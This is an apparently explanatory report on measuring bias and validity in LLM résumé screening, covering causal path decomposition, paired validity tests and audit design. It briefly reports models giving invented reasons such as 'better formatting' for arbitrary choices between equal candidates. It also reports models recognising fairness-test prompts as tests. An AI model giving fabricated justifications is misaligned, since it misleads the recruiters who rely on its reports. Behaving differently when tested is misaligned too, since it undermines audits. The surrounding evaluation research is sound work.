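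Write D_Π(man) for the decision a woman would receive if she counted as a man along the unfair paths Π and as a woman along all the others. The criterion is

P(D_Π(man) = 1 | record, woman) = P(D = 1 | record, woman).

Path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness if Π, the set of causal paths considered unfair, contains every path, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out. If Π contains only the direct path, which bypasses qualifications, the criterion is close to what a name swap checks.

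Some invented numbers show what difference the choice makes. Suppose a model computes

score = 20 + 4 × years of experience + 2 if the applicant is a man,

and being a man adds 1.5 years of experience on average. The direct path is worth 2 points and the path through experience 4 × 1.5 = 6, which gives men an advantage of 8 points. If the employer may count experience, a fair score removes 2 points from each man. If it may not, a fair score removes 8. Chiappa and Gillam do this by correcting the affected variable, here by subtracting 1.5 years from each man's experience, and not by throwing it away. A woman with ten years still outranks a woman with two.

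In the hospital example, the experience-only rule passes if experience is a permitted path. The other two rules still fail because they treat inexperienced men and women differently.

### How PopResume splits an effect

To measure effects along different paths, an auditor needs applicants whose qualifications differ between groups as they do in real life, but a paired test removes those differences. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) therefore generated 60,884 résumés from American population statistics. They took each person's gender, race, age, state and education from census survey data, the pattern of work experience from a long-running household survey, and plausible names from government records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

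The researchers sort everything that the trait may influence into two sets. B contains the qualifications (education and years of experience), and R contains the proxies (name and state). Y is the model's score out of 100, x₀ stands for a woman, and x₁ stands for a man. The calculation requires only five average scores, and the values below are invented.

| Applicant counts as | Qualifications typical of | Proxies typical of | Average score |
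|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, E[Y_x₀] | Women | Women | 60 |
| Man, E[Y_x₁] | Men | Men | 61 |
| Man, E[Y_x₁,W_x₀] | Women | Women | 64 |
| Man | Women | Men | 65 |
| Man | Men | Women | 60 |

The total effect compares men as they are with women as they are:

TE = 61 − 60 = 1.

The direct effect changes the group and leaves every qualification and proxy alone:

NDE = 64 − 60 = 4.

The indirect effect then changes the qualifications and proxies:

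NIE = 61 − 64 = −3.

The researchers split the indirect effect into a part through qualifications, BIE, and a part through proxies, RIE. The order of the changes can matter, because a degree may count for more under one name than under another. They therefore calculate each part in both orders and take the average. Changing the qualifications last moves the score from 65 to 61, and changing them first moves it from 64 to 60:

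BIE = ½ [(61 − 65) + (60 − 64)] = −4.

Changing the proxies last moves it from 60 to 61, and changing them first moves it from 64 to 65:

RIE = ½ [(61 − 60) + (65 − 64)] = 1.

Men gain 4 points directly and 1 through names and addresses, but lose 4 because they are less qualified on average. An auditor who compared only the average scores would find a seemingly harmless difference of 1 point.

Averaging can also hide the proxies' effect. If the last score in the table were 62 instead of 60, the proxies would lower men's scores by 1 point in one order and raise them by 1 point in the other. RIE would then be zero, even though the proxies changed the scores in both orders.

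### What the résumés showed

Yu and colleagues tested résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, received the résumés as text. Four models that accept images, including GPT-4o, received them as pictures, with and without a photograph of the applicant. Each combination of occupation, model, résumé format and trait (gender or race) was one case, for a total of 120. In 80 of these, the résumé had no photograph and never stated the trait. The researchers counted an effect if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. A case can show more than one of these patterns.

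| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state the trait | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving no detectable total | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Chance alone would produce about 4 direct effects in 80 cases, far fewer than the 49 found. But 32 of the 49 were small, at less than 1 point out of 100. The 26 direct effects of gender also went in both directions, with 15 favouring men and 11 favouring women.

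GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers differed by only 0.03 points in total between men and women, because opposing effects nearly cancelled out. Men gained 1.63 points through qualifications, while women gained 0.88 directly and 0.78 through proxies.

The tests used models from 2023 to 2025 and job descriptions without any employer description. They show how to separate a disparity into components, but not whether a company's careers page changes any of those components.

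### Can a text-only model have a direct effect?

A model scoring a résumé without a photograph receives the applicant's name, state, education and work history, but not their gender. The rules used to generate the résumés drew only on these details and the applicant's age. Any influence of gender must therefore pass through the text. Yu and colleagues explain the direct effects by saying that models infer gender from details such as names and use the inference in scoring. But their list of proxies includes names, so an effect through a name should count as a proxy effect.

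This is probably partly because the analysis measured the text coarsely. It sorted first names by whether they are typical of men, women or neither, and by the age group they suggest. It reduced states to four regions and seven levels of education to three. A model can react to differences within these categories, and the method then attributes that reaction to the direct path. Some of these differences are in qualifications. For example, associate's and bachelor's degrees fall in the same category, so if more women than men in it had bachelor's degrees, a model that preferred the higher degree would appear to favour women directly.

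The direct effect of gender is also hard to estimate, because it requires scores for men whose names look like women's, and real name records contain very few. The estimate therefore depends on a few unusual applicants and on the statistical model that fills in the missing data. When Mistral 7B scores teachers, the interval for the total effect runs from 1.3 to 2.0 points, while the interval for the direct effect is much wider, from 3.0 to 7.8.

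The published results fit this worry. In 19 of the 26 cases with a direct effect of gender, the estimated proxy effect had the opposite sign. For Mistral 7B and construction labourers, the direct effect was −2.43 points and the proxy effect was +2.43. The method has probably split one small reaction to names into two large effects with opposite signs, though the model could instead favour women and also favour masculine names by the same amount. The Mistral result is one of the six cases of cancellation, and in three of the others the proxies also accounted for most of the offsetting effect.

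For text-only screening, the sum of the direct and proxy effects is probably safer to rely on than either effect alone. Adding them loses little, because an employer can't normally defend a preference for a gender or for a name that signals it. The sum for GPT-4o-mini and software developers is still about 1.7 points in women's favour, but the effect for Mistral and construction labourers disappears. Neither sum corrects for qualifications that the analysis measured too coarsely. A better check, which Yu and colleagues suggest but have not yet carried out, is to build a bias of known size into a model and see whether the method recovers it.

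A photograph does open another route, because it is on neither list. Adding one made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons. For InternVL2 8B and construction labourers, men's direct advantage rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The total effect rose just as much, so a simple comparison of averages would have detected this increase.

### Who decides what counts as a qualification?

Yu and colleagues call their lists one plausible choice among several, and some entries are easy to dispute. They list education as a qualification for all five occupations, but a degree has little to do with most construction labouring, and the Supreme Court rejected Duke Power's diploma requirement on similar grounds. They list state as a proxy, but American nurses need a licence that is valid where they work. Moving a variable from the qualifications to the proxies can make a defensible disparity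 indefensible, even though no score has changed.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the user decide which influences are fair. For each output, the user specifies which variables may carry an influence, and the system makes the model write text that removes all other influences. In the paper's example, an analyst generating stories about job applicants allows gender to affect salary through education. Any path from gender to salary that includes education is then acceptable, even if it continues through employment, but a path through employment alone is not.

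To guarantee that a method can measure the permitted paths, the list of permitted variables must include every earlier variable that the trait affects and that influences something on the list. For example, an analyst who permits employment must also permit education, because education affects employment. An employer may therefore be unable to permit one variable without also permitting an earlier one that it would rather leave out. If the list doesn't meet this condition, the calculation needs stronger assumptions.

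Older screening software computes a score from the qualifications it receives, but a generative model can also fill in missing facts from its own assumptions. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) shows how to separate a disparity caused by how the model weighs the facts from one caused by what it infers about who has which qualifications. For example, if an employer is described as wanting leaders and a résumé doesn't mention leadership, a model might assume more of it in men. Auditors who check only the qualifications written on the résumé would miss this source of bias.

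### Does it make sense to treat race as a cause?

All the causal criteria depend on what would happen if someone's race or gender were different. Some legal scholars and philosophers think this question is confused, at least for race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual model of discrimination is wrong because it represents race as a treatment applied to otherwise identical people. In her view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it. That requires an account of what racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of fairness, and no measured difference can supply either.

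The technical version of the problem is that finding the effect of one variable in a causal model requires changing it while holding the others fixed, but if race is a social category, then names, schools and neighbourhoods are part of what makes it up. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), which goes on to defend causal models, illustrates the difficulty with the example of Jamal. If we make him white but keep his name and his degree from Howard University, the name and the degree no longer mean what they did.

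The philosopher Lily Hu makes a related objection to path-specific fairness in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019). In her example, Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, might have 3.7 at the same school, 3.9 there after adjusting for that school's racial gap, or 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby after adjusting for the national racial gap. The gaps are all equally real, so we can't use causal facts to choose between these versions of Greg. Hu suspects that we pick the one whose result already seems fair to us, in which case the causal analysis adds nothing.

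Defenders have tried to find something easier to change than race itself. Mossé and colleagues describe three proposals, in which the cause of worse treatment is the employer's perception of race, a component of race, or a signal of race such as a name. Researchers usually choose perception and commonly equate its effect with disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the two are the same, and note that studies that assume they are could establish or discredit claims in court.

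Mossé and colleagues reply differently, using the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. These are two descriptions of one cause at different levels of detail, and nobody could change the object from red to blue while leaving it crimson. Race may relate to names, schools and neighbourhoods in the same way. Changing race would then mean changing some of them, but race could still be called a cause. The researcher has to say which ones make up race and which are merely associated with it, and people can then dispute that list openly.

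A name swap on a language model shows whether writing Todd Baker instead of Tamika Williams changes the decision, which requires no theory of race. The critics' objection applies when someone says what the name stands for. It applies much more strongly to counterfactual fairness and to the total effect in PopResume, because both depend on what a person's education or career would have been if they had belonged to another group.

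Hu is right that no causal fact determines which paths are fair, but causal analysis can still show which paths affect a decision. Keita and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's salary gap came from descriptive words and not from names, which nobody could have learned by deciding which outcome would be fair.

### When the relevant qualifications depend on the employer

Suppose the 200 applicants to the hospital also apply to a games studio, where experience with confidential records is useless. The studio interviews everyone who has finished a side project, which half the men and half the women have done, regardless of their experience. A model that follows both employers' requirements selects men and women for interview at equal rates for the studio and at rates 20 percentage points apart for the hospital, even though names don't affect its decisions.

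The studio's result satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, while the hospital's violates both. The hospital violates equalized odds because experience identifies capable men there more often than capable women. If gender influenced experience, the hospital also violates counterfactual fairness by counting it, even though the job calls for it. Both employers can satisfy conditional parity and path-specific fairness, but only with a separate list of qualifications for each.

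Using one list everywhere gives wrong answers. If an auditor applies the studio's list to the hospital and compares men and women with side projects, 60% of the men and 40% of the women get interviews, which looks like discrimination. A list that is too long can hide discrimination. If it includes "polished style", for example, a preference that works against one group can pass as a qualification. The employer should therefore write the list before it sees any results, and two employers with the same requirements should have the same list.

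Even a good list of permitted qualifications leaves open how much each may count. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes that a permitted path should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. Suppose men's extra experience makes their average performance 3 points better at the hospital and no better at the studio. Experience should then create a 3-point difference in the model's scores for the hospital and none for the studio. If it creates a 6-point difference when the model is given the hospital's description, half of that difference is unjustified. This approach leads to demographic parity if no paths are permitted and to predictive parity if all are. Under predictive parity, a given score means the same chance of success for both groups.

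This limit lets an employer description change the weight of a qualification only as much as the qualification's value changes. Few employers have the performance data to apply the limit, and the data may be biased. If supervisors at the hospital underrate women, a model that matches their ratings will underrate women too.

A cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. Suppose that experience gives every man a 51% chance of success and every woman a 49% chance. Accurate scores differ by only 2 points, but a rule that interviews anyone above 50% selects all the men and none of the women. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore assesses the score and the cutoff separately. Under weak business necessity, a permitted path may affect the score as much as it affects the real outcome, but the cutoff may not enlarge the difference. Strong business necessity allows the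 cutoff to enlarge it. An employer whose description makes a model stricter would therefore have to justify the cutoff as well as the qualification.

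## Can one test check that a model follows qualifications and ignores the rest?

An employer could satisfy most of the fairness criteria above by drawing lots. If a program picked 100 of the hospital's 200 applicants at random, men and women would have the same chance of an interview, and so would capable men and capable women. The program would also pass a name-swap test, since when swapping the names changed its decision, the change would favour each name about equally often. But it would turn away half of the people with the experience the job requires, and measuring the gaps between groups would not reveal this.

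*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a single test of whether a model prefers the better-qualified applicant and whether it treats equally qualified applicants as equal.

### Two axioms and two scores

For a given job j, the researchers divide everything a résumé can contain into relevant attributes, X⁺, and irrelevant ones, X⁻. Skills, degrees and years of experience that the job calls for go into X⁺. Names, race, gender and unrelated hobbies go into X⁻. Every attribute belongs to exactly one of the two sets. If f(c) is the set of attributes that candidate c has, a valid screener must obey two axioms:

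Strict preference: if f(c) ∩ X⁺ ⊃ f(c′) ∩ X⁺, then c ranks above c′.

Indifference: if f(c) ∩ X⁺ = f(c′) ∩ X⁺, then c and c′ rank equally.

Suppose a job requires SQL and Python, and experience with Docker is a bonus. Someone with all three must rank above someone with only SQL and Python, whatever their names. Two people who have SQL and Python but not Docker must tie, even if one plays chess. The axioms do not determine how someone with SQL and Docker compares with someone who has SQL and Python.

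The screener sees two résumés and either picks one or abstains. The test uses a set S of pairs in which one candidate is better qualified and a set E of pairs in which both are equally qualified:

criterion validity = (pairs in S where the model picks the better candidate) / (all pairs in S)

discriminant validity = (pairs in E where the model abstains) / (all pairs in E)

Some simple rules show why an auditor needs both scores.

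| Rule | Criterion validity | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|
| Always toss a coin | 50% | 0% |
| Always abstain | 0% | 100% |
| Pick the better candidate, toss a coin if equal | 100% | 0% |
| Pick the better candidate, pick the man if equal | 100% | 0% |
| Pick the better candidate, abstain if equal | 100% | 100% |

The rule that favours men gets the same two scores as the rule that tosses a coin between equals. To tell them apart, Castleman and colleagues also report selection rates, which show how often each group's candidate wins when the two candidates are equally qualified. If the model must choose one, each group should win about half the time.

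The names of the scores come from psychological testing, where criterion validity has a stricter meaning. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, lists criterion-related evidence among the traditional ways to justify a selection test. Such evidence usually shows that people with higher scores later do better at the job. Castleman and colleagues replace job performance with a ranking they constructed themselves. They had good reasons, because performance data cover only the people an employer hired, and past recruiters' choices may be biased. But a model could score 100% on their test without picking people who go on to do the job well.

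### How to build a pair

The researchers collected 186 advertisements for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. A language model extracted the required and preferred qualifications from each advertisement, then wrote a base résumé with all of the required ones and none of the preferred ones. Removing k required qualifications (where k was 1, 2 or 3) made a weaker candidate, and adding k preferred ones made a stronger one. For equal pairs, the model reworded the base résumé, and the researchers added names, awards or memberships that suggested different groups. Employers keep posting new jobs, so an auditor can keep making pairs that are not in any model's training data.

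In one example, the job is to manage the translation of products for foreign markets. The base résumé belongs to Ashanti Mack, who has more than three years of experience, a business degree and a record of managing outside translation firms. The researchers created a second résumé, for Domonique Booker, by adding two preferred qualifications, a degree in a related field and experience with automation. Booker has the same job history, but her degree is in computer science and she worked with translation firms to introduce AI tools, so she is the correct choice. Both names come from the list for Black women, so the candidates don't differ in race or gender.

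The model being tested received both résumés in random order, along with the job description. It had to justify its choice in a sentence or two and then answer "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN". Its instructions were to abstain if the candidates were equally qualified. The candidates were unequally qualified in 2,361 pairs and equally qualified in 4,448.

### How nine models did

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The ranges in the table cover résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used these two models separately to avoid depending on one model's writing.

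| Model | Criterion validity, k = 1 | Criterion validity, k = 3 | Discriminant validity, software engineers | Discriminant validity, nurse practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% | 61% |
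| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% | 99% |

For the median model, 93% of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on about 4% of unequal pairs but picked the weaker candidate in only about 0.3%. An employer that sent abstentions to a human reviewer would therefore take some extra time but rarely miss the better candidate. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

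Llama 3.3 70B had excellent discriminant validity, but much of its success with equally qualified pairs came from a general tendency to abstain. It abstained about half the time even when one candidate had a single extra qualification.

The researchers also repeated the test with real résumés from a Reddit forum, edited in the same way. Criterion validity for software engineers fell by 9 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell only from 97% to 92%, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 72% to 43%. This check used ten résumés for each of two occupations, but it suggests that the main figures are too high.

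### Who wins when candidates are equal

When only the names differed, the models picked candidates from each group over equally qualified rivals at similar rates, between 10% and 12%. When a membership or award signalled a candidate's group, they picked White men 14% of the time and the other three groups 22% to 25% of the time.

The second result is harder to interpret. A Black woman might chair the "Black Women in Computer Science Initiative", while her White male rival chairs the "European Computer Science Society" or has an award from a European men's professional association. A reader may not think these achievements are equivalent, as with the women's engineering network discussed earlier, so the results for names are cleaner evidence.

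When the researchers removed the option to abstain, White men had the lowest selection rates. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at recognising the stronger candidate but still had clear disparities, while GPT-5's were negligible. A model can therefore rank unequal candidates well and still treat equal candidates unevenly.

The pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German. Castleman and colleagues suggest that the language requirement had some effect, though they don't explain how. The models may have treated a German surname as evidence of fluency, since nearly all the White names that the researchers give as examples have one, such as Schmitt, Koch or Schroeder. If so, a legitimate requirement led the models to consider surnames, which were irrelevant because both résumés had the same qualifications. There were only four advertisements for this job, so the result may also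 be chance.

### Two ideas from software testing

Programmers often have to test software without knowing the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 2020; first issued as a report in 1998) proposed checking how a program's answers relate to each other. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits can still check that the program gives the same answer for the sine of π − 1.234. If the answers differ, the program has a fault.

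*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language software with a toolkit called CheckList. The toolkit includes invariance tests, in which a change to the input should not change the output, and directional tests, in which it should move the output in a known direction (*Test It Before You Trust It*, 2025). A test of discriminant validity is a kind of invariance test, and a test of criterion validity is a kind of directional test.

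Failing such a test shows that something is wrong, but passing one proves little. A program that returned 0 for every angle would pass the sine test. Similarly, in Chen and Xiao's experiment, rewriting résumés changed only 4% of a simple keyword-matching program's decisions, far fewer than for any language model they tested. But the program scored the stronger candidate higher just 49% of the time.

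Mutation testing normally measures how good a set of tests is. A programmer makes small changes to copies of a working program to introduce faults, then counts how many of these copies, called mutants, the tests catch. Castleman and colleagues treat the base résumé as the program, its edited versions as the mutants and the language model as the set of tests. A good model should detect a missing qualification but should not distinguish a résumé from a reworded copy with another name. The reworded copy corresponds to an equivalent mutant, which is a program that looks different but behaves identically.

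*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) points out that no procedure can always decide whether two programs behave the same, so some equivalent mutants will slip through. Auditors face a similar problem with résumés, although deciding whether two résumés are equivalent is a matter of judgement rather than logic. When a model prefers one of two supposedly equal candidates, the model may be at fault, or the rewording may have changed something that matters.

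### Is the intended answer always right?

Castleman and colleagues checked samples of their pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, but some of the answers they count as errors still look defensible. In one pair, the only difference was that the stronger candidate's summary claimed a "technical curiosity and passion" for new technology. Six of nine models abstained, and many recruiters would too, because they have read such claims before. In another pair, one résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, but the advertisement accepted equivalent practical experience in place of a degree, and the candidate with no listed education may have had that experience.

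The translation job has a similar problem. Booker's résumé adds a bullet point about AI tools but omits the one on Mack's résumé about managing budgets and service agreements. A manager who cared mainly about budgets could reasonably prefer Mack.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked experts in the relevant fields to check the ranking. Each comparison involved one added or removed qualification, and the form highlighted the edited text. The experts agreed with the intended order in only 79.6% of 186 judgements. The jobs and résumés differed from those in the earlier experiment, so we can't compare the figures directly. But the experts' result suggests that a score of 87% to 93% with one changed qualification may be close to the highest worth aiming for. Beyond some point, a higher score may mean only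 that the model counts items on a list more literally than an expert would.

### Real applicants are rarely nested

Most job applicants have some qualification that the others lack. If one has more experience and another has a useful certificate, neither set of qualifications contains the other, so the axioms don't determine who should win. Yet legitimate tailoring matters most in these cases. The test can show that a model gives some credit for a useful skill, but not that it gives the right amount.

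Castleman and colleagues argue that if a model is valid on pairs, its choices will form a consistent ranking of a larger pool, but this is true only for pairs the axioms cover. Suppose Ana knows SQL and Python, Ben knows Python and Docker, and Chloe knows Docker and SQL. A model could prefer Ana to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Ana without breaking either axiom, which would leave no best candidate.

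The same résumés can still help measure how much each qualification counts. Roy and colleagues scored every combination of three removed requirements and estimated the effect of each. For a software job, removing evidence of database skills lowered a candidate's score by about 20 points out of 100 with GPT-OSS-120B, while removing evidence of automated testing lowered it by about 4. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removing evidence of testing raised the score by about 2 points, which is the wrong direction, though the researchers give no margin of error. An employer could compare these weights with its own priorities, and could run the same pairs under several employer descriptions to see whether the weights change when they should.

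### Does it matter that models wrote the résumés?

Models react to who wrote a text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote to equivalent ones written by people. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, then had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage for any writer shrank to 0.12 points.

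This has a limited effect on Castleman and colleagues' results because the same model wrote both résumés in a pair, so a preference for its style would help both candidates equally. They also found that Claude and Gemini didn't consistently do better on résumés they had written themselves. But the difficulty of the pairs still depended on which model wrote them. GPT-4o-mini, for example, picked the better candidate in 90% of Gemini's pairs with two changed qualifications but only 74% of Claude's. Clean, uniform résumés probably make differences easier to spot, which would help explain the lower scores on the edited Reddit résumés.

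### Abstaining and breaking ties

Forcing a model to choose between candidates can create misleading results, even though an employer with one interview slot left can't abstain and many screening systems must return a ranking. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared Australian résumés with and without a section suggesting the applicant's ethnic background. When ties were allowed, seven of nine open-weight models declared one in at least 94% of pairs. Without that option, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. A comparison with Anglo candidates then gave a selection ratio of 0.39, meaning that one side won 39% as often as the other, which would look like severe discrimination.

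The ratio returned to normal once ties were possible, but that alone doesn't show that the models had no preference, because a model with a slight preference may also declare a tie when it can. When the models scored résumés one at a time, any common difference between Anglo and minority candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100, which is better evidence.

Models can also tie applications too easily for the ties to be informative. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models from 2026 four applications with identical content, and the models tied them every time, whether the names suggested different races or the applicants only had different hobbies. When asked what such a prompt was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. High discriminant validity on near-identical résumés may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real screening. But when the researchers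 mixed applications of different quality, the models described only 2% of the prompts as such tests, and the researchers still detected no racial gap.

Breaking a tie need not be unfair either. When GPT-5 chose between equally qualified men and women for wind turbine technician jobs, it abstained in 66% of pairs, picked the man in 17% and the woman in 17%. Discriminant validity counts a third of these decisions as failures, although neither gender was favored. When Gemini 2.0 Flash chose between equally qualified Black and White nurse practitioners, it picked the Black candidate in 37% of pairs and the White one in 14%. Only the second pattern disadvantages a group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) use a measure that reflects this distinction. They show each pair in both orders and count a tie as half a win, so a model scores the ideal 50% whether it abstains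 or picks each group equally often.

The advantage of abstention over an even split is that the employer learns there was a tie. Castleman and colleagues found models justifying arbitrary picks with invented reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A recruiter who read that would think the model had found a real difference. If the model abstains, the employer can look for further evidence or draw lots openly.

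### Newer models and other ways of asking

Roy and colleagues came closest to repeating the test on 2026 models. They used four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, and compared several ways of asking for a judgement. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which removing required qualifications lowered the model's average score or made it shortlist the candidate less often over repeated runs.

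| Model | Score out of 100, one removed | Score out of 100, three removed | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79% | 100% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 86% | 93% | 7% | 36% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 79% | 100% | 0% | 14% |

A yes-or-no decision can hide a difference that appears in the model's scores. For the software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered the candidate's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three skills the advertisement required, but it still shortlisted this weaker version every time. This is a screening failure, and it means that a model can do well when comparing two résumés and still let unqualified people through when it judges them one at a time.

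In side-by-side comparisons, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. The models in *Beyond the Name* tended to favour the first résumé instead, so an auditor can't correct for order with one fixed adjustment and has to test every pair in both orders.

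## How is a test across several employer contexts designed and read?

The tests in the previous section show how a model behaves under one job description. To find out whether an employer description changes how much an applicant's name affects the model's decisions, an experimenter has to run the same applications under several descriptions, including some that give the model no reason to change any decision. The design below combines parts of several published experiments.

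### Eight versions of one prompt

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that will screen programmers. Every prompt contains the same job advertisement, which lists the required skills. The neutral version also includes about 300 words on something irrelevant, such as the history of the office building. Most of the other versions add only one thing to that text, so they are all about equally long.

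| Version | Text added to the advertisement | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | – |
| Neutral | History of the building | Nothing |
| Name | Neutral text, with a famous company named as the employer | Nothing |
| Tone | Careers-page prose of the same length, without any requirement | Nothing |
| Records | Neutral text and a sentence about handling confidential records | Applicants with that experience gain |
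| Projects | Neutral text and a sentence about building small products alone | Applicants with finished side projects gain |
| Strict | Neutral text and a limit on the number of interviews | Fewer interviews in both groups |
| Full | The hospital's own careers page | Only what its stated requirements justify |

The experimenter takes 250 résumés that meet the basic requirements and makes three more versions of each: one that adds experience with confidential records, one that adds a finished side project, and one that removes a required skill. The experimenter then makes two copies of each of these 1,000 résumés, one with a name from group A and one with a name from group B. Running all 2,000 applications under eight prompts takes 16,000 requests, or 32,000 if each request is run twice.

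The test should include unqualified applicants because a model can also be unfair in their favour. Yashwant and colleagues point out that a model could raise the scores of everyone with a certain identity and pass an audit that only checks whether qualified applicants are still selected.

The experimenter fills in the last column of the table before running the test. It helps to have people who don't know the test's purpose read each text and list the requirements they find. If they find one in the tone version, such as "thrives under pressure", the text needs rewriting, because a model that acts on a stated requirement isn't making a mistake. Chen and Xiao ran an automatic check on their rewrites, which rejected 5 of 510 résumé versions.

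### Three measurements

The first measurement is the response to real requirements. Suppose that under the neutral text, experience with confidential records raises the interview rate by 5 points in both groups. Under the records version, it raises the rate by 35 points in group A and 20 points in group B. The response is 35 − 5 = 30 points for A and 20 − 5 = 15 for B. The model has adapted to the job, but the extra increase for the same experience is half as large in group B, so this isn't legitimate tailoring.

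Stability under empty changes is the share of decisions that stay the same when only the employer's name or the tone changes. Some decisions also change between two runs of the same prompt. If 9% of decisions differ between the neutral version and the one with a famous name, and 4% differ between two runs of the neutral version, the name accounts for roughly 5 points. A model that interviewed every candidate would be perfectly stable, so this figure means little without the first one.

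The last measurement is the gap between groups in each version and how much it changes from the neutral version. A gap that is already present in the neutral version can't be due to the employer. If a gap appears only when the famous company is named, the name caused it. If the strict version produces as large a gap as the hospital's careers page, the careers page may only have raised the standard.

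### From split pairs to a gap

Each version of the prompt gives 1,000 pairs. Suppose that under the bare prompt, the model selects only the group A applicant for an interview in 20 pairs and only the group B applicant in 18. With the full description, the counts are 90 and 20.

| | Bare | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Only A interviewed | 20 | 90 |
| Only B interviewed | 18 | 20 |
| Gap | 0.2 points | 7.0 points |
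| McNemar's statistic | 0.03 | 43.3 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −1.0 to 1.4 | 5.0 to 9.0 |

McNemar's statistic for the full description is (|90 − 20| − 1)² / (90 + 20) = 43.3, far above the usual limit of 3.84. The interval comes from the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of résumés to another. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of pairs,

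standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

For the full description, the standard error is √(110 − 4.9) / 1,000, or 1.03 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap.

The change in the gap is 7.0 − 0.2 = 6.8 points. If the errors in the two versions are independent, its standard error is √(0.62² + 1.03²) = 1.20 points, and the interval runs from 4.5 to 9.1. The experimenter has to make this calculation even when one gap is statistically significant and the other isn't, because the two gaps can still be almost the same size. For example, a gap of 2.5 points with an interval from 0.1 to 4.9 is significant, and a gap of 2.3 with an interval from −0.1 to 4.7 is not. Keita and colleagues therefore claimed a difference between two gaps only if they had tested it directly.

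Both versions use the same résumés, so calculating the change for each résumé and then averaging the changes is more precise. If 12 pairs favour the same name in both versions and none switch from one name to the other, the standard error falls from 1.20 to 1.09 points.

Reusing résumés can also make a result look more precise than it is. The 1,000 pairs come from only 250 work histories, and a history that produces a split in one version is likely to do so in another. If the four versions of a résumé have a modest correlation of 0.2, the interval for the 7-point gap widens to 4.5 to 9.5 points. The usual remedy is to recalculate the gap thousands of times on random samples of work histories, keeping each history's four versions together. Chen and Xiao resampled whole occupations, though they warn that 17 are too few for precise intervals.

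The same problem makes Karvonen and Marks's error bars too narrow. If the result for each of their four anti-bias instructions has a standard error of 2 points, their formula gives √(4 × 2²) / 4 = 1 point for the average. But if the same résumés split under all four instructions, the correct standard error is still 2 points.

The number of pairs needed to detect a gap depends on how often pairs split. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ when a share s of pairs split,

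n ≈ 7.85 × s / δ².

Detecting a 1-point gap takes about 3,000 pairs if 3.8% of them split, as under the bare prompt, and about 8,600 if 11% split, as under the full description. Detecting a 1-point change in the gap from one prompt to the other takes about 11,600 pairs, because the noise in both gaps adds.

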